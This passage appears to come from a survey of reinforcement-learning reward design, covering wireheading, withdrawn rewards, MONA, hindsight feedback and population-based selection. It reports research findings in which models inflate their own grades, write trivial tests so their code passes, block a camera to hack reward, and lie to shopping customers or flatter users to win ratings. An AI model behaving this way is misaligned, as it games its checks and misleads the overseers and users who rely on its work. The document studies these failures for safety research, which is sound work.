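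They derived a condition that guarantees addiction by this definition, and another that makes the drug worse over a whole game. On a board n squares wide with a snake that starts at length L₀, these are

(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀  and  k < u

The experiments used an 8×8 board, a starting length of 4 and γ = 0.9, so the first condition required k to be above 55. Since u had to be larger still, one drug would make the snake fill at least 60 of the 64 squares. Behzadan and colleagues ran a version with k = 6 and u = 8, which they describe as meeting both conditions, but it fails the first. Addiction is still possible in that version, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

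Agents were trained 20 times in each version of the game. Where the drug gave no reward and no growth, the agents kept improving and reached much higher scores. In the two versions with a rewarding drug (k = 1.5 with u = 4, and k = 6 with u = 8), they levelled off early and ate slightly more drugs than seeds, though the difference was not significant.

The drug gave an ordinary reward that the agents could learn to predict, so the experiment did not test Redish's mechanism. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that the agents were stuck in a mediocre policy and that more exploration could free them. The snake's faster growth may also have made the game harder to learn.

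### Three causes of compulsive repetition

An agent that repeats an act endlessly may therefore have one of three quite different problems.

| Cause | Is repeating the best policy? | Effect of further training | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward favours repetition | Yes | The agent gets better at it | Change the reward |
| The value estimate never settles | Not necessarily | The preference gets stronger | Repair the error signal |
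| The agent hasn't explored or learned enough | No | The repetition may stop | Improve exploration or credit assignment |

OpenAI's boat circled for points because its reward favoured repetition. The same is true of any agent in a cycle that yields positive reward and is worth more than the alternatives. Metoyer's agents lost reward by repeatedly dropping and picking up a key, so their problem was in how they learned. The Snake agents probably had the same problem, although nobody calculated the best policy for that game.

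The temporal-difference error can help separate these cases. If the average error for the repeated act stays above zero however long training lasts, the estimate of the act's value isn't settling. An average near zero is less informative, because it is expected both when repetition is optimal and when the agent has learned the loop's value accurately but never found anything better. Distinguishing those two requires finding a better policy or showing that none exists.

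Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms contain nothing like D. An artificial agent would probably need a bug, or a way to tamper with its own learning signal, to become addicted in Redish's sense. Tampering with the reward is much easier to arrange.

### Language models that grade themselves

In the 1950s, researchers found that rats would repeatedly activate electrodes in their own brains, even when this meant giving up other rewards. The term "wireheading" comes from these experiments. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) studied a simple equivalent in which a model's grade for its own work becomes its reward.

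They first prove that tampering is optimal when it always earns more than honest work can. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, tampering always gives 1, and honest work gives at most r, which is less than 1. With discount factor γ, tampering forever is worth 1/(1−γ). Doing one honest step first is worth at most r + γ/(1−γ), which is lower by at least 1 − r. This difference doesn't depend on γ, so making the agent more or less farsighted doesn't prevent tampering. Metoyer's agents could also tamper, by resetting their needs, but their total relief had a cap, so the best policy still included the task. Here the agent can collect the full reward at every step by tampering.

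Africa and Ting then trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds. They compared three set-ups:

- *Control*: an external score sets the reward, and the model gives no grade.
- *Honest*: the model grades its answer, but the external score still sets the reward.
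- *Selfgrade*: the model's own grade is the reward.

When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95. Its external score was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control set-up.

On summaries, self-grades exceeded external scores by about 0.92 in the Selfgrade set-up and 0.55 in the Honest one, so more than half of the gap appeared without any incentive to inflate. Some of it may not be overconfidence, because the external score measured word overlap with a reference summary, and a good summary in different words can score badly. The comparison between the two set-ups is more useful than either gap alone, since they used the same grading prompt and differed only in whether the grade counted.

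Grade inflation was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make inflation more tempting, but they didn't test this. A simpler explanation may be that the maximum grade is 1, so a model that is right 80% of the time can't inflate its average grade by more than 0.20.

Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting speculate that a capable model may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward. But correct answers brought no reward in this set-up, so Mistral may have kept an ability it already had.

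The experiment is good evidence that training will teach a model to inflate a grade that sets its reward. It is weaker evidence on whether a model would look for a way to tamper that its designers hadn't provided, because writing the grade was part of the assignment. It also doesn't show that either model represented reward as its aim, because policy-gradient training makes high grades more common whether or not the model represents what they are for. Africa and Ting's warning that more capable models might inflate grades that don't affect reward, for example to influence whether a company deploys them, is a conjecture.

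### Imagined approval

People may reward themselves more subtly, by imagining that others approve of them. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes that the human brain has an innate reward for approval, especially from friends and people one admires, and that imagining this approval triggers a weaker version of the reward. Someone who wears the kind of jeans their friends like can feel a little pride even when alone. Byrnes thinks people reward themselves this way almost constantly, perhaps 10,000 times a day, and compares it to an addiction.

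For an agent to reward itself by thinking, its reward must respond to thoughts as well as events. Byrnes gives the example of someone who realizes, an hour after a confusing remark, that it was a compliment, and feels pleasure then although nothing outside has changed. Byrnes explains such cases by a learned predictor that feeds into the reward. Such a predictor would be useful because, if only the sight of a dangerous spider were unpleasant, a person could end the unpleasantness by closing their eyes. If the belief that a spider is nearby is also unpleasant, the person still has a reason to move away.

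Byrnes's account is conjecture, and the figure of 10,000 is a guess, but the account suggests why an agent that can reward itself might still pursue other things. Africa and Ting's proof assumes that tampering gives the highest possible reward. In Byrnes's account, however, imagined approval is much less rewarding than real approval, so a person who can easily imagine being admired would still have a reason to impress someone.

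## Rewards that are withdrawn: what the agent keeps pursuing

A person can imagine a friend's approval and keep acting on it while the friend is away. Artificial agents usually have no such substitute for a missing reward. Designers often remove rewards, either during training or by ending training, and the agent's behavior afterward depends mainly on whether it is still learning.

Companies usually freeze a language model's weights before they release it. The model then gets no reward, but its policy no longer changes, so it behaves as it did at the end of training. Similarly, a corridor agent with frozen values would keep circling after the designer removed the lap reward. This persistence reveals little about what an agent represents as its aim, because freezing preserves both habits and goals. How a reward-seeking model acts when no grader is present is a separate question.

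### Unlearning at zero reward

If the agent keeps learning after a reward is withdrawn, the behaviour usually fades, which psychologists call extinction. Suppose pressing a lever ends the episode and used to give a reward of 1, and the learning rate is 0.5. Once the reward stops, each press brings less than the agent predicted, so its estimate of the value of pressing falls from 1 to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and is below 0.01 after seven presses.

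Extinction takes much longer in the loop. For example, a one-step learner with γ = 0.99 might value the loop at 24.6 and the goal at 9.14, and always pick the higher. On the first lap without a reward, only the last step has a prediction error, of −1, because the other three steps never earned a reward. Each position's estimate depends on the next position's, so high estimates around the loop keep one another high. The agent still values the loop at 23.7 after 10 unrewarded laps and at 14.2 after 100, and it runs 177 before leaving for the goal.

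Some algorithms would not unlearn the behaviour at all. With GRPO, for example, if every response in a group scores 0, the reward neither reinforces nor discourages any of them, so the behaviour changes only if another part of the training objective favours a change.

### An internal substitute for a caregiver

People keep many of the values they learned from their parents long after the praise stops. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, propose that a learner builds an internal model of its caregiver's rewards and uses it when the caregiver is gone. The learner's total reward is

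U = R_e + P·R_s + (1 − P)·R_i

where R_e comes from the environment, R_s from the caregiver and R_i from the internal model. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise.

The test used 5×5 grids with a green square and three obstacles in random places. The caregiver gave a reward of 0.4 when the agent reached the square, and each move forward carried a penalty of 0.045. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left. An ordinary PPO agent quickly stopped reaching the square, while an agent with the internal model kept reaching it as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

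Turning on the spot carried no penalty, so without the caregiver the best policy was never to move forward. Continued training taught the ordinary agent this policy, so its decline was not simply extinction. The other agent still received reward as it persisted, because it now supplied its own.

The internal model also helped with harder grids. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents with one obstacle, then gave them 6,000 episodes with five obstacles and no caregiver. These agents did significantly better than agents whose policies were frozen after the first phase. They did not differ significantly from agents that still received the caregiver's real rewards, although ten runs per group could be too few to detect a modest difference. The internal model worked better on new grids than the frozen policy, perhaps because it only has to recognise a rewarding event, whereas a policy has to produce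 the whole sequence of moves that leads to it.

However, this depended on training the model with enough data. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner used a twelfth as much, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the agent reached the square less often. In one example it went round in loops, apparently because errors in the model had created something like a positive cycle.

In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second player reached the square. To make this possible, the agent had to move a boulder out of that player's way. The agent with the internal model kept helping after the caregiver left. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a real caregiver might instead praise the agent for moving the boulder. Their agent would then learn to value moving boulders, without understanding that this was a way to help.

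### Shaping that designers phase out

Designers often plan from the start to withdraw a reward. *CompetEvo* (2024), for example, trains simulated fighters with frequent rewards for basic skills and a large reward for winning. The skill rewards shrink to zero over half or all of the training, until the reward depends only on the result of the fight.

Fading can spoil the guarantee that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. In the repaired corridor, the positions along the loop have potentials of 1, 2 and 3. Suppose γ is 1 and the designer multiplies the shaping reward by a weight that falls 10% per step. A lap then earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 − 2.187 = 0.52, because the weight has fallen by the time the agent has to pay the reward back. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the correct form, with the weight w inside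 the potential:

F = γw(k+1)Φ(s′) − w(k)Φ(s)

The rewards for the lap now add up to 0.9 + 0.72 + 0.567 − 2.187 = 0. In practice, most weights shrink so slowly that the mistake changes the total for each lap very little.

An abrupt withdrawal has a different problem, at least for value-based learners. Once Q-learning has settled under shaping, its estimates in each state are lower than the unshaped values by Φ(s). If the designer suddenly removes the shaping, the error on each step is

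δ = Φ(s) − γΦ(s′)

This error is the old shaping reward with its sign reversed. A step towards the goal that used to earn an extra 1 now produces an error of −1, so the learner briefly treats progress as worse than expected. The best policy hasn't changed, but the agent may stop following it until its estimates adjust.

### Habits that outlast their reward

A policy can also keep habits it learned from a withdrawn part of the reward if the remaining reward doesn't discourage them. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images. For the first 200 steps, they rewarded it for using tools well, such as zooming in on the right region or rotating a page upright. For the next 200, they rewarded only correct answers in the right format. The model still made about three to five tool calls per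 question, while a model rewarded only for answers from the start made about one.

Dong and colleagues conclude that the tool rewards left a lasting way of reasoning, but on some tasks the answer reward would have maintained it anyway. On rotated and flipped documents, the two-stage model scored 77.3 and the answers-only model 62.6, so using tools clearly helped. On ChartQA-Pro, a set of questions about charts, the calls look more like a habit left over from the tool rewards. There, a version that averaged 2.65 calls per question got 39.1% right, compared with 37.6% for the answers-only model. Extra calls didn't reduce the reward for a correct answer, so training put little pressure on the model to drop them.

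### Which schedule works best?

In *From Sparse to Dense*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) directly compared reward schedules. Every agent got a reward for reaching a goal, and some also got potential-based shaping rewards for approaching it. The table shows average scores when the reward schedule changed about a quarter of the way through training.

| Schedule | Robot arm | Lunar lander | Playroom maze |
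|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward only | 0.0 | 142.5 | 17.5 |
| Shaping throughout | 64.2 | 139.7 | 18.9 |
| Shaping withdrawn | 0.0 | 142.4 | 17.6 |
| Shaping added | 94.2 | 168.9 | 25.8 |

After the shaping rewards stopped, the robot arm did no better than if it had never received them. This isn't good evidence of forgetting, because the agent may not have learned to reach the goal before they stopped, and without them it had almost nothing to learn from.

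Adding shaping late worked best. Park and colleagues compare this to Edward Tolman's experiments, in which rats that first explored a maze without food did better once food appeared than rats that had found food there all along. But the timing mattered a lot. When shaping started earlier, the robot arm scored about 66, hardly better than with shaping throughout. One of the earlier start times lowered the lander's average to 63.4, with huge variation between runs.

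For language models, *ToolRL* (2025) varied the balance between a reward for correct formatting and a reward for correct tool calls. The table shows percentage accuracy on BFCL, a tool-use benchmark.

| Model | Correctness weighted more throughout | Equal weights throughout | Abrupt shift to correctness | Gradual shift to correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.2 | 39.5 | 38.9 | 45.7 |
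| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.0 | 51.8 | 50.7 | 53.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.1 | 42.5 | 41.3 | 46.9 |

Shifting the weights abruptly after only 30 training steps did slightly worse with every model than keeping them equal throughout. The gradual schedule also started from equal weights, so the starting point alone can't explain the poor result. The format reward shrank but never disappeared, so this was a test of changing a reward rather than withdrawing it.

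In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), fully withdrawing partial credit had mixed results for models trained to plan trips under constraints such as a budget. One schedule began with partial credit for each constraint and ended with reward only for a perfect plan. Of four reward designs, it gave the best success rates for the models with 1.5 billion parameters (34.9%) and 3 billion (49.9%), but the worst for the model with 7 billion (57.0%, compared with 62.8% when the partial credit stayed). The small models' gains over the next-best design were under 2 percentage points, which chance alone could produce with 1,000 test tasks. The large model's loss is harder to attribute to chance. Perhaps that model could still learn from the partial credit when it was withdrawn.

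### When early experience outweighs later data

An agent may also keep an old behaviour because its network has become worse at learning. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how agents tend to overfit their first experiences, which damages later learning. In one experiment, training an agent too heavily on its first few interactions could ruin the rest of its training. In another, an affected agent collected data good enough to learn from but could not use it, so the fault lay in its network and not in the data.

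*Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that recent work has moved away from early overfitting as the explanation and towards more specific causes that researchers can measure inside the network. Some units go dead, which means they stop responding to any input. The weights can also grow very large, and the network's internal features can become redundant. One remedy is to reset some of the weights during training.

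One practical test for an agent that keeps pursuing a withdrawn reward is to train a fresh network on the new task with the same data. If the fresh network learns the task, the old agent's persistence is probably a learning failure rather than a sign of a deeply held goal.

### Byrnes on when to stop updating desires

If continued training can erase a good behaviour, a designer might want to stop training while the agent still has it. Byrnes's blog post *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* examines this idea for a hypothetical AI that works somewhat like a human brain. One algorithm learns about the world, and another adjusts the system's desires to fit its reward, much as temporal-difference learning adjusts values. For example, hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes only a person's beliefs, but enjoying a new activity makes them want to do it again.

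The longer the second algorithm runs, the more closely the system's desires match the reward, including its mistakes. If the reward depends on human feedback, the system may develop a desire to force people to give good feedback. Turning off the desire updates would stop this change while still letting the system learn facts.

But the system would then keep whatever preferences it had at that moment, which could depend on its training environment, the order in which it learned things, or even the random seed. The corridor learner with γ = 0.9 needs about 400 choices before it prefers the goal. Freezing its values after 300 choices makes it circle the loop forever, while freezing them after 500 makes it go to the goal.

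Byrnes thinks a bigger danger is that desires rest on vague concepts. A system that wants "human flourishing" would have to decide what that means in situations unlike any it has met. People can consult their social instincts in such cases, but the system would have only its old associations with the phrase, which might conflict.

Stopping at a fixed time also assumes that training instils the intended desire before the agent learns exploits. Byrnes doubts this. If people punish a system for misleading them, it may well learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because they punish it when they notice. In that case its desires would be wrong from the first update.

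Byrnes is more hopeful about pausing only some updates, as human brains may do. In this account, the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings only while those people are physically present. Someone can then keep caring about an absent friend, rather than caring a little less each time a small betrayal goes unnoticed. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's internal reward model similarly learned only while the caregiver was present. Yet the agent with too little data still learned to exploit the model's errors, so pausing updates to a reward model doesn't protect it from a policy that keeps learning.

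It is unclear how far the argument applies to language models. Byrnes accepts that the line between desires and behaviour is blurry in systems trained by adjusting a policy directly. One reader of the post objected that models such as Claude Opus already reason sensibly about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions from their training data. The reader added that much of human morality comes from culture rather than instinct. In answer to a similar objection, Byrnes says that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so even outlandish examples may be familiar to a language model. A real test would need a situation new to the model, and such situations are hard to find in advance.

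## Short-sighted training: judging actions before or after their consequences

One way to limit the harm from a flawed reward is to stop updating the agent. Another is to keep training it but prevent later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions. The agent then has no incentive to set up an exploit that yields reward several steps later, but it also can't learn from delayed success. Someone has to judge each action before its consequences are known, and the agent may be able to mislead them.

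### Short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a method of this kind at Google DeepMind called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high return from an undesired strategy that takes at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. Such strategies can be hard to detect because early steps can interfere with later evaluation or lead to situations that no person has seen before.

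Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a in state s that maximises

r(s, a) + γV(next state)

MONA replaces the second term with approval:

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

The term A is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another model. Training optimises each action for its own total, as if γ were 0, so any foresight has to come from the forecast.

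In the corridor example, suppose the overseer wants the agent to reach the goal. The overseer scores each step by the goal's reward of 10, discounted at 0.9 per step, assuming the agent heads for the goal from then on. A step into the corridor gets 3.87. A step onto the loop gets 2.54, because it delays the goal by four steps. Neither step has an immediate reward, so the agent chooses by approval alone and enters the corridor. The lap still gives a reward of 1, but that reward comes three steps later and doesn't count towards the choice at the start.

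Approval can't create a positive cycle either, because training never adds it up across steps. Knox and Stone's agents with γ = 0 had the same protection and the same drawback, which was that their trainers had to teach them the right move in every square.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about what each kind of agent has an incentive to control. They use an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, that an agent has an incentive to control something only if a chain of causes runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward in its objective. Under ordinary training, an action affects the next state and, through it, every later state and reward in the episode, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. Under MONA, the objective includes only the immediate reward and the approval, so the agent has an incentive to control those two and the immediate result of its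 action, but nothing later.

Even when the theorem holds, the agent has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a bad action look promising to a human overseer.

### Writing one's own tests

In the first experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) had to solve short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, each pairing an input with the correct output. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The first model then wrote the program, and its main reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed. A penalty of 0.002 per character discouraged long programs.

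Farquhar and colleagues trained ten models with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA. Both groups received the same rewards. The only difference was that under MONA, the reward for the program didn't count towards the step of writing the tests. The score for the tests acted as the approval.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary models wrote trivial tests. For a problem about sorting a list, one model wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its program returned the list unchanged. Later in training, the ordinary models wrote programs that returned a constant. These models got higher rewards than the MONA models but did much worse on a separate set of good tests. The MONA models also tried trivial tests during training, but training did not reinforce those tests for making the next step easier.

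The set-up was somewhat artificial. Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They think this instruction changed how it explored.

The second experiment, on loan decisions, gave a similar result. Ordinary training taught a model to use information its designers wanted it to ignore, but MONA did not.

### Blocking the camera

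The third experiment used a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The designers wanted the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera pointed at the hole ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent got a reward of 1 per box and lost 0.01 per step, with a limit of 50 steps. If it blocked the camera with one box, the agent could get both boxes into the hole. The reward for the second box equalled the penalty for 100 steps, so blocking the camera was the best policy whenever there was time.

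Farquhar and colleagues first found the best policy for a corrected reward that penalised the second box. They then set the approval for each action to the value of the resulting state under that policy. This is a best case for MONA because the overseer already knows the right solution.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reports figures from the training data that the MONA team released. The table also includes the best result from Heath's follow-up, in which a learned model gave the approval.

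| Training with PPO | Blocked the camera (%) | Behaved as intended (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 7.7 |
| MONA, exact approval | 0 | 99.9 |
| MONA, learned approval | 0 | 11.9 |

Heath trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the learned approval. The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety because Heath's agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that rarely achieves anything has little opportunity to hack. Longer training might produce the intended behaviour or cause the hacking to return.

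MONA also removed the exploit when an agent started out using it. Farquhar and colleagues began with a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA training replaced this with the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed to learn it.

They also added random noise to the approval and varied how many steps ahead the agents optimised. With exact approval, optimising one step ahead was enough to learn the task, and longer horizons made hacking more common. With noisier approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. With no approval, agents also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but they hacked less than agents with very noisy approval.

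But a designer who can't detect hacking wouldn't know where the safe range of horizons ends. When Farquhar and colleagues changed the grid so that blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons became safe. They acknowledge that in practice designers would have to guess cautiously.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

An overseer might try to improve a forecast by checking what actually happens. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

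1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves actions that would help.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on.
3. The overseer asks a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and uses the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
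6. The agent finishes the task for real, and the overseer bases the approval on its actual return.

The last option is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning. In the corridor at γ = 0.99, an overseer who based approval on long-run return would give the first step onto the loop 24.6, the return from endless laps, and would give the corridor 9.14. The agent would therefore circle again, even though it looked only one step ahead.

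Even the third option can fail. Traders in a prediction market might notice that an agent has set up an exploit and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would see only the high prediction and approve the exploit.

To test outcome-based approval, the researchers returned to the loan task and let a frozen model finish each episode. Approval for the first step depended on how well the frozen model's decision scored. The trained model soon learned to steer the frozen one, and the hack came back. Freezing the second model had removed the agent's incentive to cooperate with its later self, but the agent still had an incentive to influence the model that acted next, because its action could again affect the objective through a later outcome.

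### What MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, a model could write a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. Some models did this, although the length penalty made it a poor strategy. Telling users what they want to hear is another single-step hack.

The size of a step therefore matters. If a step is too long, the agent can carry out a whole exploit within it. If it is too short, the overseer may have to judge an enormous number of tiny actions. The researchers advise using the largest step that an overseer can evaluate accurately, as long as no single step could do unacceptable harm.

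An agent trained with MONA also misses good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Go has an exact reward, so there was no reason to distrust a surprising strategy. When the reward is flawed, a surprising strategy may be brilliant or an exploit, and people may not be able to tell which.

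An agent trained with MONA can do more than copy its overseer. If the overseer's approval equals the exact value of continuing with an expert's policy, MONA provably does at least as well as the expert by the measured reward. If it equals the exact value of continuing with the best policy, MONA finds the best policy. Both results assume exact forecasts that real overseers don't have.

The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They saw MONA as preparation for systems whose strategies people can't evaluate.

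### The case for waiting

MONA relies on forecasts, which an agent can make too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings or comparisons of the models' answers. People usually give this feedback right after reading an answer, before acting on it.

The main experiment used a shopping chatbot. A simulated customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could only learn about three products by asking the chatbot. Buying nothing had a utility of 0, and buying an unsuitable product had a utility of −1. The utility of buying a suitable product was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

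Suppose none of the televisions has 8K resolution. If the chatbot says so, the customer buys nothing and gets a payoff of 0. If it claims that one does, the customer leaves happy but gets a payoff of −1. Immediate feedback favours the false answer because the customer's rating depends on a belief the chatbot has just created.

Liang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the evaluator a likely outcome before asking for a rating. The simulated customer makes a choice, another model simulates what happens next, and the customer then rates the chatbot. The chatbot's claims about a television don't affect how the television is simulated, so a false claim can't make it perform better in the simulation.

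The table shows the average utility for customers of Llama-2-7B, a small language model, after training with PPO.

| Feedback used in training | Utility |
|---|---|
| Immediate | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a larger model | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, the average satisfaction rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, even though the advice usually harmed customers. The last row suggests that the simulation doesn't have to be very accurate to help.

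Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a newer model, Llama-3-8B, with 200 people. The participants rated the chatbot twice on a scale from 1 to 5. Between the two ratings, those who had bought something learned whether it met their requirement.

| Feedback used in training | First rating | Second rating | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
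| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical for both chatbots, so they didn't show which was better. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, these ratings also didn't correlate significantly with how well the customers did.

An evaluator can still look too soon. Liang and colleagues prove that if an evaluator sees only the first N steps of the consequences, the estimated difference in value between two policies can be wrong by as much as

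γ^(N+1) · (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The shopping task suits this method because the customer can check the resolution straight away. Much advice, such as career or health advice, takes longer to prove right or wrong.

### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

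OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), suggests a more complicated cause. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because users in a small trial liked it.

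The episode fits Liang and colleagues' argument but doesn't test it, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. It is also unclear whether waiting would have been enough. A customer soon finds out that a television has the wrong resolution, but someone whose chatbot praises a bad plan may stay pleased with the chatbot for months.

### Where the two approaches conflict

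Farquhar and colleagues worry that an agent can manipulate the outcomes used to judge it, while Liang and colleagues worry that it can make an evaluator's forecasts too optimistic. Both problems are real, and the experiments don't contradict each other because they changed different things. The main MONA experiments kept the feedback the same and changed whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions. The shopping experiments scored one conversation at a time and changed what the evaluator knew.

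The conflict is over whether outcomes should influence the score. The shopping chatbot and the loan task with the frozen model are the closest comparison. In both, a second model acted on the trained model's message, and the result determined the score. Scoring by the result made the shopping advice more honest but brought back the hack in the loan task.

The most likely reason is that the final score in the shopping task measured what the designers wanted, a suitable product at a good price, while in the loan task the researchers had deliberately used a final score that rewarded something they didn't want. Feedback based on outcomes reproduces any faults in how the outcome is measured.

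Simulation reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The chatbot can't change the simulated television, but it can influence which television the customer buys. If the simulation ends after a day, the chatbot has an incentive to recommend a television that looks good on the first day and breaks in the second year.

Waiting for the outcome therefore seems better when it is easy to check and the agent can't interfere with the check. Forecasts seem better when the agent could corrupt the measurement but an overseer can still judge single steps. If the agent could corrupt the measurement and the overseer can't reliably judge single steps, neither method is enough. Farquhar and colleagues prefer forecasts for future superhuman systems and would use other methods to deal with flattery. Their preference depends on a judgement about which problem will be easier to solve, and their experiments don't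 settle that.

An overseer can also judge each action after seeing only its immediate result. Shah recommends this for computer-using agents in the discussion below a blog post, also called *MONA*, because it seems safe and would prevent many simple errors. The overseer could see that a click had opened the wrong page, for example, without rewarding the agent for everything that happened afterwards. The post itself is stricter, and in it Farquhar, Lindner and Shah insist that approval must not depend on an action's real consequences.

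OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction goes much further. It could expose flattery that users come to regret, but it could also reward a model for making its users easier to satisfy.

### When selection rewards what training ignores

Setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee that an agent will ignore the future, because something outside the training rule may still reward later effects. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action.

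| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward but subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that maximizes only the current reward should therefore always defect, averaging −0.5 per step, compared with 0 for an agent that always cooperates.

Agents trained with REINFORCE and γ = 0 learned to defect, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Although each agent still learned with γ = 0, large populations often learned to cooperate. An agent that had cooperated on the previous step tended to score higher at selection time, so the procedure copied cooperative agents. More frequent selection strengthened the effect.

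Q-learning with γ = 0 sometimes failed even without this outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last action mostly gets 0 when it cooperates, because it also cooperated the step before, and −0.5 when it defects, because it also defected the step before. It can therefore estimate that cooperating is about as good as defecting, although defecting gives a higher reward at the current step whatever the agent did before.

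As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of cooperating then went to the next agent to arrive, and cooperation fell to nearly the level seen without selection. But the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time when there were ten of them and selection happened after every step.

The remedy did not work in a more realistic simulation of a system that recommended news articles. Showing an article increased users' interest in its topic and affected which users stayed. The system had to predict clicks, and it could improve either by learning what users liked or by making them more predictable. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. When systems with the same accuracy were compared, population-based training caused extra change only above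 60% accuracy, which suggests that only fairly capable systems improved their predictions by influencing users.

Companies that develop language models also select among versions. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update influenced the decision to release it, though one decision selects much less strongly than hundreds of rounds of copying. If a company repeatedly kept whichever version retained the most users over several months, it could favour models that make people dependent on them, even if training never rewarded anything beyond a single reply.

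### A short-sighted objective can produce far-sighted behaviour

An agent trained without later rewards can still work towards a distant goal. The MONA agent in the corridor walks ten steps to its goal, even though training optimises each step separately. Conversely, the slow learner described earlier, with γ = 0.9, circled the loop for hundreds of choices even though the goal scored higher under its objective. An observer therefore can't tell from an agent's behaviour how far ahead its training counted rewards.

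In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can acquire foresight. It can come from optimisation, when later rewards reinforce earlier actions, or from the reward itself, when an overseer rewards actions that seem useful for the future. MONA removes the first source and keeps the second, so the agent learns only plans that make sense to the overseer.

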